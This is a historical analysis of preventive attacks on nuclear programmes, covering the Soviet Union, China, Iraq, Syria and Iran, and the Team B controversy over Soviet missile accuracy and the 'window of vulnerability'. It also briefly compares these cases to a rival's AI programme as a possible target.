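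President Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war seriously for a time. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that if deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely became too expensive, the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". This resembles Powell's point that a long arms race can become so expensive that war looks preferable to continued peace.

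In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, suggested provoking a war with the Soviet Union before its hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army's chief, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked officers that year what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By the end of the year, he had approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

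By 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 nuclear weapons. It provoked crises over Berlin from 1958 and over Cuba in 1962, but it never went to war with the United States.

If a simple version of loss framing were right, the United States should have been more reckless. Its leaders saw that they were losing a unique advantage, and some wanted to use it while it lasted, but the government accepted the loss. The bargaining model explains this more easily. In that model, no shift in power makes attacking worthwhile once war is destructive enough, and Eisenhower expected even a victorious war to be ruinous.

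### China's bomb

The United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China was much weaker than the Soviet Union and could not strike American cities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces, from declassified records, how American officials studied an attack and decided against it.

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the gravest event of the decade. In July 1963 intelligence analysts thought a test possible in early 1964 but more likely later that year or in 1965. They assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had in their first bombs, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that American officials thought was unfinished.

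In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open military force unrealistic if the United States acted alone, but thought that Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

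Kennedy then turned to Taiwan. In September he discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did the most thorough work. In a 1963 study he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". He expected China's leaders to stay cautious because China would still be far more exposed to American weapons than the United States was to Chinese ones. He thought the main danger was political, because China's neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate it.

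In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, of options for attacking China's nuclear programme. He saw some advantages, since destroying the programme would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he thought the United States might not know where all the important sites were, and even a successful attack would set the programme back only about four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might strike Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Much of the world would also condemn an unprovoked attack.

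On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack alone and unprovoked. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson also wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam and was running for election as the candidate of peace.

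China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time but would probably occur within six to eight months. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its later conduct mostly matched Robert Johnson's forecast. American fears were slow to fade, and in 1965 navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, although China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Restraint also had drawbacks, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and China later helped Pakistan build a bomb. Even so, Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, which seems right given how little the United States knew about its targets.

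Robert Johnson's studies may help explain why the desire to attack China's nuclear programme faded between Kennedy's presidency and Lyndon Johnson's. They offered a different forecast of how a nuclear-armed China would behave, and this may have mattered more than the date of the test. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, remained drawn to an attack partly because he expected the political consequences of a Chinese bomb to be much worse than the studies did. The change between presidents would be evidence for loss framing if the desire to attack had faded while the forecast stayed the same.

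### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor from France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the reactor, which should have made it hard to use for weapons. But Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, expected Saddam Hussein to build several bombs and spoke of another Holocaust. He therefore saw a threat to Israel's survival, which in the bargaining model can make an attack rational even if it does the attacker serious harm.

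Israel also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid. They had seen the same evidence as Begin but thought the danger was less immediate, so their disagreement with him does not show that only Begin was in a loss frame.

The raid on 7 June 1981 destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

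It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons programme. Iraq had been exploring the technology without a firm decision to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed money and scientists to enriching uranium in secret. This route was slower and harder than using plutonium, and the programme was badly run, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

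Captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings complicate her account. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied them and found that he had hoped before the raid that a bomb would help him fight Israel, so he might have started a weapons programme even without the raid. Even so, the raid pushed the work into places that outsiders could not see. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed. Inspectors dismantled most of the programme after that war.

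In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's analysts dissented, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that some aluminium tubes, a central piece of evidence, were meant for enriching uranium. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and had found no sign of a revived programme by March 2003, when the United States invaded. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

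About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the Iraq War and its aftermath. The government went ahead in 2003 because it was confident in a false estimate, whereas officials in 1964 who knew they had gaps in their intelligence had held back.

### The strikes on Iran

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme and opened it to unusually thorough inspections. Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in his first term, which freed Iran to produce highly enriched uranium and abandon the extra inspections (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). The United States also had a commitment problem, since a president cannot bind his successors.

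By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. A bomb needs about 90%. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel called its strikes pre-emptive, but by the usual definition the attack was preventive. Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* disputes that Iran was about to build a weapon. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iran's main enrichment plants regularly and had not reported any diversion of uranium.

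The strikes did severe damage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a sudden loss of power had probably disabled some 15,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges at the Natanz plant, and that Iran would probably have to build new facilities to recover. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, which drew on satellite images, also found that the strikes had destroyed key infrastructure. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment had found only a limited effect, but with low confidence.

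According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the IAEA still believed in November 2025 that Iran's uranium had not left the bombed sites, but Iran refused to let inspectors check.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes what followed. Iran struck back at targets including Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, by attacking ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end sanctions.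 The ceasefire broke down about two weeks later, although talks continued.

Assessments of the second war differ partly because they measure different things. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, describes a think tank's finding that the strikes had wrecked important facilities and killed people central to building a weapon. A month later the IAEA's view of the programme had hardly changed, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). But the agency had no access to the bombed sites, so its assessment does not show that the strikes had no effect. In August experts told ynet that Iran might still hold enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs if it were enriched further (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*,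 2026).

The first attack stopped the IAEA from inspecting a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen it. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

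Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). American and Iranian officials were also quietly negotiating to avoid another major round of fighting, according to Salem (2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

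The strikes almost certainly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But they left outsiders knowing less about the material Iran already had, and the attackers went back to war only eight months later. As with Osirak, the effect on Iran's intentions may take years to become clear. Iran has been attacked twice while it had no bomb, which gives it an obvious reason to want one, but it also has reason to fear that a new attempt would bring another attack.

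### Why states attack some programmes and not others

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed a dataset of all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. A 2009 version of the study also reported that the results challenged the view that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters states from attacking.

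Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers got the same figures when they reran the original data and code. The 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain. Rerunning the calculation does not test the pattern on new cases, but the attacks on Syria and Iran fit it, since both countries were autocracies hostile to their attackers.

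The finding on retaliation is harder to accept because the measure groups plans with attacks. A government that plans an attack but cancels it for fear of retaliation still counts as having seriously considered attacking, so the measure could hide the effect of that fear. In his later chapter, Fuhrmann himself cites military costs as one reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea.

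| Target | Decision | Key sites | Main retaliation feared | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | No attack | Poorly mapped | Invasion of Western Europe | About 200 weapons by 1955 |
| China, 1963–64 | No attack | Several, one misidentified | Strikes on Taiwan or US bases | First test in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air raid | One reactor | Limited | Covert programme until 1991 |
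| North Korea, 1994 | No attack | One main complex | War in South Korea | First test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 2003 | US-led invasion | None active | Chemical or biological attack | No programme found |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli air raid | One reactor | Limited | Reactor not rebuilt |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israeli and US strikes | Several, some deep underground | Missiles, closure of Hormuz | Uranium unaccounted for |

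Expected hostility was present in every row, so it does not distinguish the programmes that were attacked from those left alone. The United States left China's programme alone even though China was an autocracy that had fought it in Korea only a decade earlier. Hostility seems to explain which programmes a state considers attacking, while the expected downsides of an attack and its chance of success do more to explain which ones it attacks.

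William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later recalled that the United States had been prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme that year. But a war would have devastated South Korea, and a diplomatic deal offered an alternative. Israel's two air raids carried much less risk, since each had a single vital target in a country poorly placed to retaliate. Attacking Iran was riskier than those raids because it had many sites and could do serious harm in return. That risk had fallen by 2025, after Israel badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah.

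The Syrian case shows how much perceived threat matters, because Israel and the United States both considered bombing the same reactor. Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he declined because he feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, and because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme to go with the reactor. Israel felt more threatened and attacked on its own. The prospect of condemnation and doubts about intelligence may therefore deter a state less when it fears that a rival's bomb would threaten its survival.

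Allies mattered in several cases. The Joint Chiefs thought an attack on China would be much more dangerous without Soviet help. In 2025 Israel needed American bombers to have a good chance of damaging Iran's plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Moral objections are harder to isolate, because officials usually raised them alongside practical ones. Ridgway's moral objections and those in NSC-68 seem to have been sincere, but such objections did not stop the invasion of Iraq half a century later.

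An AI programme shares some of these features. It depends on large buildings that satellites can find and on scarce equipment that is hard to replace, it has both civilian and military uses, and outsiders struggle to tell how far it has advanced. But China and the United States each have many data centres and several leading companies, so losing one site would not stop either country's work. The owner of a finished model can copy it to another site, whereas lost enriched uranium has to be made again. No test explosion would show that a country had reached a dangerous level of AI, and no agency like the IAEA inspects for it. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which none of the countries attacked in the table had, so the closest precedent is the American decision in 1954 not to attack the Soviet Union.

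## Team B and the American window of vulnerability, 1976 to 1983

About 20 years after Eisenhower rejected preventive war, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in nuclear arms. They warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period of unusual exposure to Soviet attack or pressure. They expected it to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles entered service later in the decade. Soviet records that became available after the Cold War make it possible to check the forecasts behind this fear.

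### The claim

In the 1970s the United States kept its long-range nuclear weapons on bombers, submarines and about 1,050 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The silos were fairly safe while Soviet warheads were too few and too inaccurate to destroy them. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), which draws on the papers of a senior Soviet defence official.

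A missile with ten warheads could attack five silos with two warheads each. By the late 1970s, Americans who debated nuclear strategy often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its 1,400.

The president would still have submarines and bombers after such an attack, but submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive. The president could quickly retaliate only against cities and other soft targets, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. A president who foresaw this might not retaliate at all. If Soviet leaders believed that, they could take greater risks in a crisis without firing anything.

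The last steps of this argument were the weakest. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on an American president's restraint after some 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the submarines and bombers could still destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy, measured by value. The president might also have launched the ICBMs before Soviet warheads reached them.

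### From Nitze to Reagan

Paul Nitze, who had led the writing of NSC-68 in 1950, did much to spread the argument. In articles published in 1976 and early 1977, he compared the total weight that each side's surviving missiles could carry after a first exchange. The Soviet Union had an advantage on this measure because its missiles were larger. Other experts doubted that this advantage mattered, since both sides would still have far more weapons than they needed to destroy each other.

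In November 1976 Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, academics and business and union leaders who wanted a larger military. It campaigned against SALT II, the arms treaty that President Carter signed in 1979, because the treaty left the Soviet advantage in large missiles mostly intact. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Ronald Reagan, a member of the committee, ran for president in 1980 on the charge that Carter had let the country fall behind. After he won, he appointed dozens of the committee's members to government posts.

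Henry Kissinger's change of mind shows how far opinion had moved. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that in 1974, just after arms talks in Moscow, he dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable, and he worried about the prospect of Soviet superiority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reports that he expected five to seven dangerous years.

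Loss framing could explain this change, because the United States had been clearly ahead until the late 1960s and people adjust slowly to losses. But Kissinger also had a political reason to play down superiority in 1974, when he was defending his own negotiations, and he had left office by 1979.

### How many silos would have survived

The chance that a warhead destroys a silo depends on its lethal radius, the distance within which its explosion would wreck the silo, and on its median miss distance, within which half of all warheads land:

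chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50%. Because the ratio is squared, small differences in accuracy matter a great deal.

Podvig assumes that 85% of Soviet missiles would work and that a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch would destroy an American silo. By a standard blast formula, a 0.4-megaton warhead, typical of the newer Soviet missiles, produces that pressure out to about 300 m when it explodes at ground level. American intelligence thought these missiles had a median miss distance of 220 to 280 m. If the median miss is 220 m, a warhead that works has a 72% chance of destroying its target silo, which falls to 62% after allowing for missile failures. A silo therefore has a 38% chance of surviving one warhead and about a 15% chance of surviving two.

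| Source of the miss distance | Miss distance | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left of 1,000 after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, newer missiles | 220 m | 62% | 148 |
| American estimate, newer missiles | 280 m | 47% | 285 |
| Soviet records, newer missiles | 350 m | 34% | 437 |
| Soviet records, newer missiles | 430 m | 24% | 572 |
| Soviet records, older UR-100N | 650 m | 12% | 780 |

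The top two rows roughly match what American intelligence reported in 1981, that two warheads per silo would destroy 75% to 80% of the silos. It expected that share to reach about 90% by the middle of the decade. A 1978 estimate was even more pessimistic, forecasting that only about 17 of 1,000 silos would survive an attack in 1988.

The Soviet records suggest that roughly half of the silos would have survived. The largest Soviet missile had slightly more powerful warheads and a miss distance of 370 m, so about 420 silos would have survived an attack with it. By 1981 the Soviet Union had enough of its newer missiles to aim two warheads at every silo, so accuracy was the main limit on what it could destroy.

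Podvig's evidence shows that the Soviet threat to American ICBMs was much smaller than Americans believed at the time. His conclusion that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most of them is slightly too strong, because a well-executed attack might have destroyed a little over half in the early 1980s, and in his own model the Soviet force did barely reach, in 1991, the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

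The calculation doesn't account for the longer distance to American silos. Soviet engineers measured accuracy over a test range of about 6,300 km, but the silos were 8,000 to 9,000 km away, so Soviet warheads would probably have missed by more in a war. It also ignores the chance that one warhead's explosion would destroy the next before it landed. But Podvig notes that simple models like his tend, if anything, to underestimate the attacker.

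### The Team B exercise

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought the CIA and other agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to let outside experts reassess the evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976 to let outsiders compete with the officials writing that year's National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of Soviet strategic forces.

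The officials became known as Team A. The outsiders formed three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members and advisers included Nitze, the retired intelligence chief Daniel Graham and a young arms control official, Paul Wolfowitz.

In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls that his panel used the same raw intelligence as Team A, although the CIA let panel members read the most sensitive material only at CIA headquarters. They had no more than 12 weeks. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel admits that this was too little time and that the organisers deliberately chose people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to find out whether the evidence could support a good case that Soviet aims were more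 ambitious than the official estimates implied.

The panel thought government analysts relied too much on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why. In its view, analysts filled the gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans saw nuclear war as suicide, so analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons only to deter an attack.

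Team B inferred Soviet intentions from Russian history, military writings, speeches to Soviet audiences and the combined scale of Soviet weapons programmes. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they would be ready to strike first if war seemed imminent. It also thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, before the West could reverse the trend.

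This method made the panel's conclusions hard to disprove. Team B argued that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their own people, but made contrary statements to Westerners in private to influence foreign opinion. It therefore treated aggressive speeches at home as evidence of Soviet intentions and dismissed private reassurances as propaganda. The panel also did not try to compare Soviet forces with American ones or to judge whether the Soviet Union could achieve its aims, although a window of vulnerability depends on both.

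The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence endorsed the idea of outside review in its 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, but criticised the panel on Soviet objectives, saying its membership had "predetermined" the outcome. The committee also thought the government had sent relatively junior analysts to debate prestigious outsiders. It found the two technical panels more useful. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

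The press reported that Team B had reversed the official estimate, which the committee denied. But Podvig finds that Team B did influence later estimates of Soviet intentions, which described the Soviet Union as aiming to fight and win a nuclear war.

### Checking Team B's claims

The panel on missile accuracy moved the official estimate further from the truth. Before the exercise, American intelligence put the median miss distance of the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads at about 470 m. Afterward, it generally assumed about 400 m. According to Soviet records, the actual distance was 650 to 700 m. The Senate committee praised the cooperation between this panel and the government's analysts but deliberately did not judge whose estimates were right.

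Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers to have been built by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had only about 235 that year. The CIA thought the bomber was meant mainly for targets in Europe and China, but Team B pointed out that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Team B acknowledged that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft and that its crews seldom practised refuelling. The bomber's later service, mostly in regional and naval roles, fits the CIA's view better.

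Anti-submarine warfare mattered most to the wider argument because the Soviet Union could not escape retaliation unless it could find American submarines. Government analysts thought it had little chance of finding them within ten years. Team B replied that the chance was not zero, which was reasonable, since the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines by means other than sound.

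But the panel then argued from missing evidence. Given all this research, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and it suggested that the Soviet Union might already be operating such systems. No evidence of a system that could track American submarines across the open ocean has since emerged. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces still expected the submarines to remain hard to find for a long time.

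Team B was right that the Soviet Union took civil defence more seriously than the United States did. It identified new shelters and evacuation training, and estimated that the programme cost about $1 billion a year. But it wrongly concluded that, if these efforts continued, the Soviet Union could probably keep its casualties to an acceptable level, the Soviet goal being fewer than 10 million.

In a 1978 study, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million casualties if an attack came with only a few hours' warning, and tens of millions even after about a week of preparation. Evacuating Soviet cities for a week would also have alerted the United States, making a surprise attack on its silos much harder.

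The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later concluded that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. His conclusion is close to correct for the panel's forecasts of particular weapons.

### The CIA's own errors

The mistaken estimate that did most to make American silos look vulnerable came from American intelligence after the Team B exercise had ended. It put the accuracy of Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 m. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its existing missiles. Podvig thinks analysts mistook these for a new generation they had not expected until the 1980s, and so assumed the missiles had the accuracy forecast for that generation. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 m until 1988. By 1985 American intelligence had revised its estimate for one of the main missiles from about 220 m to about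 390 m, close to the Soviet figure.

American estimates also exaggerated the strength of Soviet silos, and few Americans noticed that the Soviet Union had a vulnerability problem of its own. Analysts thought the silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but none could withstand more than 1,500, and about 40% no more than 150. In 1978 American intelligence calculated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number in 1979 at about 300 and finds that it then declined as American missiles improved.

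American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high as well. In 1981 and 1982, intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming it ignored the limits in SALT II. The Soviet Union planned to have no more than 6,500 throughout the decade. The analysts had projected a steady rise, but the Soviet Union intended to hold the number level once it had replaced its older missiles.

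The CIA, by contrast, had underestimated Soviet military spending. In the mid-1970s it raised its estimate of the military's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Team B reasonably treated the earlier estimate as a serious failure, and the higher one as proof that Soviet leaders put weapons ahead of living standards.

But the CIA had changed its estimate mainly because it found that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, not because it had discovered a large hidden stock of weapons. The same missiles and tanks used up more of the economy, so the new estimate was evidence of economic weakness as well as military ambition. In 1983 the CIA reported that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976 and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Team B, by contrast, had described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and had expected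 civilian needs to impose no real limit on nuclear forces.

### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders start with the 1960s, when official estimates were too optimistic. In 1964 government analysts ruled out a Soviet attempt to match the number of American long-range missiles and bombers. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers then tripled in two years, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published evidence that the government had persistently underestimated Soviet deployments. Pipes adds that, according to an official of the advisory board, the CIA's review of its own record was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the exercise.

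Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that if the purpose was to learn why past estimates had been too low, it made sense to appoint people who had disagreed with them. By the same logic, a review in 1962, after fears of a Soviet lead in missiles had proved false, would have appointed people who had doubted the "missile gap". Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right, but Soviet records have since made accuracy a harder test for Team B to pass than the committee's test of procedure.

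Team B's defenders have a stronger case on Soviet military doctrine. Soviet officers wrote about winning a nuclear war, and their textbooks rejected the American idea that neither side could win one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as Americans do, and argues that similar mistakes distort American assessments of adversaries today. The warning is sound, but knowing that a rival's leaders may well think differently does not reveal what they think. Team B was too quick to treat Soviet officers' writings as evidence of the risks Soviet leaders would take.

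The Soviet weapons programmes suggest a more defensive purpose. Around 1970 Soviet officials argued about whether to keep vulnerable missiles that were useful mainly in a first strike or build ones that could survive an attack, and they chose the survivable ones. The Soviet Union then spent heavily on protecting its missiles' electronics against radiation, on mobile launchers and on systems to detect an attack. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. Podvig considers this unlikely behaviour for a country seeking the ability to destroy American silos.

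This evidence is not conclusive, since a country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation. But retired Soviet officers interviewed in the early 1990s also denied having sought a first-strike capability. Their testimony, the shelved warhead and the modest accuracy of Soviet missiles make Podvig's reading more convincing than Team B's.

### The Scowcroft Commission

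The American government responded to the vulnerability of its silos with the MX, a large, accurate missile with ten warheads. Carter planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada so that Soviet planners would not know which to attack. Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981, and Congress refused to pay for his alternative of placing silos close together. In January 1983, Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to find a solution.

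The President's Commission on Strategic Forces accepted the alarming estimates of Soviet accuracy, reporting in April that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all American ICBM silos with only part of its own ICBM force. But it concluded that the debate over ICBMs had become "miscast" because participants considered the silos separately from the submarines and bombers.

A Soviet attack on both silos and bomber bases would have been hard to time, because missiles from submarines close to the coast could reach the bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If Soviet planners delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, American bomber crews would have time to take off after the ICBM launch was detected. If they launched everything at once, the president would have more than a quarter of an hour to fire the American ICBMs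 after nuclear explosions at the bomber bases. Even a perfectly timed attack would leave the American submarines at sea, and the whole submarine fleet carried about 5,000 warheads.

The commission recommended putting the MX in existing silos and developing a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less valuable target. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April, including the placement of 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos. The plan would have made little sense if the silos had been as exposed as Reagan's supporters had claimed in 1980, because it put ten warheads in each silo, and a Minuteman carried at most three.

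*The Politics of Saving the MX* argues that the Scowcroft Commission mainly sought a political compromise rather than a technical answer. That seems fair, but the commission still thought a lasting Soviet advantage in destroying silos would be dangerous. Its report therefore shows that the government could accept vulnerable silos, but not that it had stopped believing they were vulnerable. *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the small missile, but the United States never deployed it. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles.

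### What the two countries did

American leaders who thought their country was becoming dangerously exposed responded by building weapons. Carter approved full-scale development of the MX missile in 1979 and increased military spending. Reagan added the B-1 bomber, a more accurate submarine missile and research into missile defence. A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have been suicidal. Building more weapons offered a way to reverse the decline, an option missing from the simple choice between attacking and waiting.

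In theory, the Soviet Union had the stronger reason to act before 1983. Anyone who believed in the window should have expected Soviet leaders to use their advantage before new American missiles removed it. In 1981 Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the idea of a window was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority had expressed it.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to save a failing client government on its border, though some Americans saw the invasion as the start of a bolder policy. Soviet leaders made no nuclear demands on the United States in the early 1980s. In December 1981 they decided not to invade Poland, where a trade union movement was challenging Communist rule, partly because they feared Western sanctions.

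The Soviet Union was also weaker than it looked. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg describes a sudden worsening in its economic performance, although Soviet leaders took a while to realise how serious the problem was. They were quicker to worry about American weapons, and in 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Each government feared the other's advantage, and the Soviet Union also responded by building weapons, including the Topol, a missile first deployed in 1985 and carried on a truck to make it hard for the United States to find.

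## Whether states that fought had misjudged their own decline

The American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1970s rested partly on bad estimates, but the United States attacked no one. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 had better forecasts of their rivals' growth, and both lost the wars they started. A government can be right about its decline and still be wrong to attack. Leaders can misjudge whether the decline is real, how fast it is, whether the rival will exploit its new strength, or whether force will stop the shift.

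| Case | Was the decline real? | Was its speed right? | Would the rival have exploited it? | Would force have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Yes | Roughly, on paper | Unknown | Only briefly, and Germany lost the war |
| Japan, 1941 | Yes | Yes, for warships | Pressure likely, attack doubtful | No |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | No | No | Impossible to test | There was no programme to stop |
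| United States, late 1970s (a window that led to no attack) | Partly | No, the forecast was too fast | No sign of it | Not tried, and probably suicidal |

The United States feared that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be much harder to coerce. That would have been a loss of relative power, even though the United States never feared that Iraq would overtake it.

A History News Network article attributes Germany's defeat to the strategy of preventive war itself, because a state that starts a war makes other states fear its motives, and they tend to unite against it.

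A rival's intentions are the hardest to check, because others can see how it uses its new strength only if the declining state does not attack. Even the Soviet Union's restraint in the early 1980s is imperfect evidence of its intentions, since American rearmament may have contributed to that restraint.

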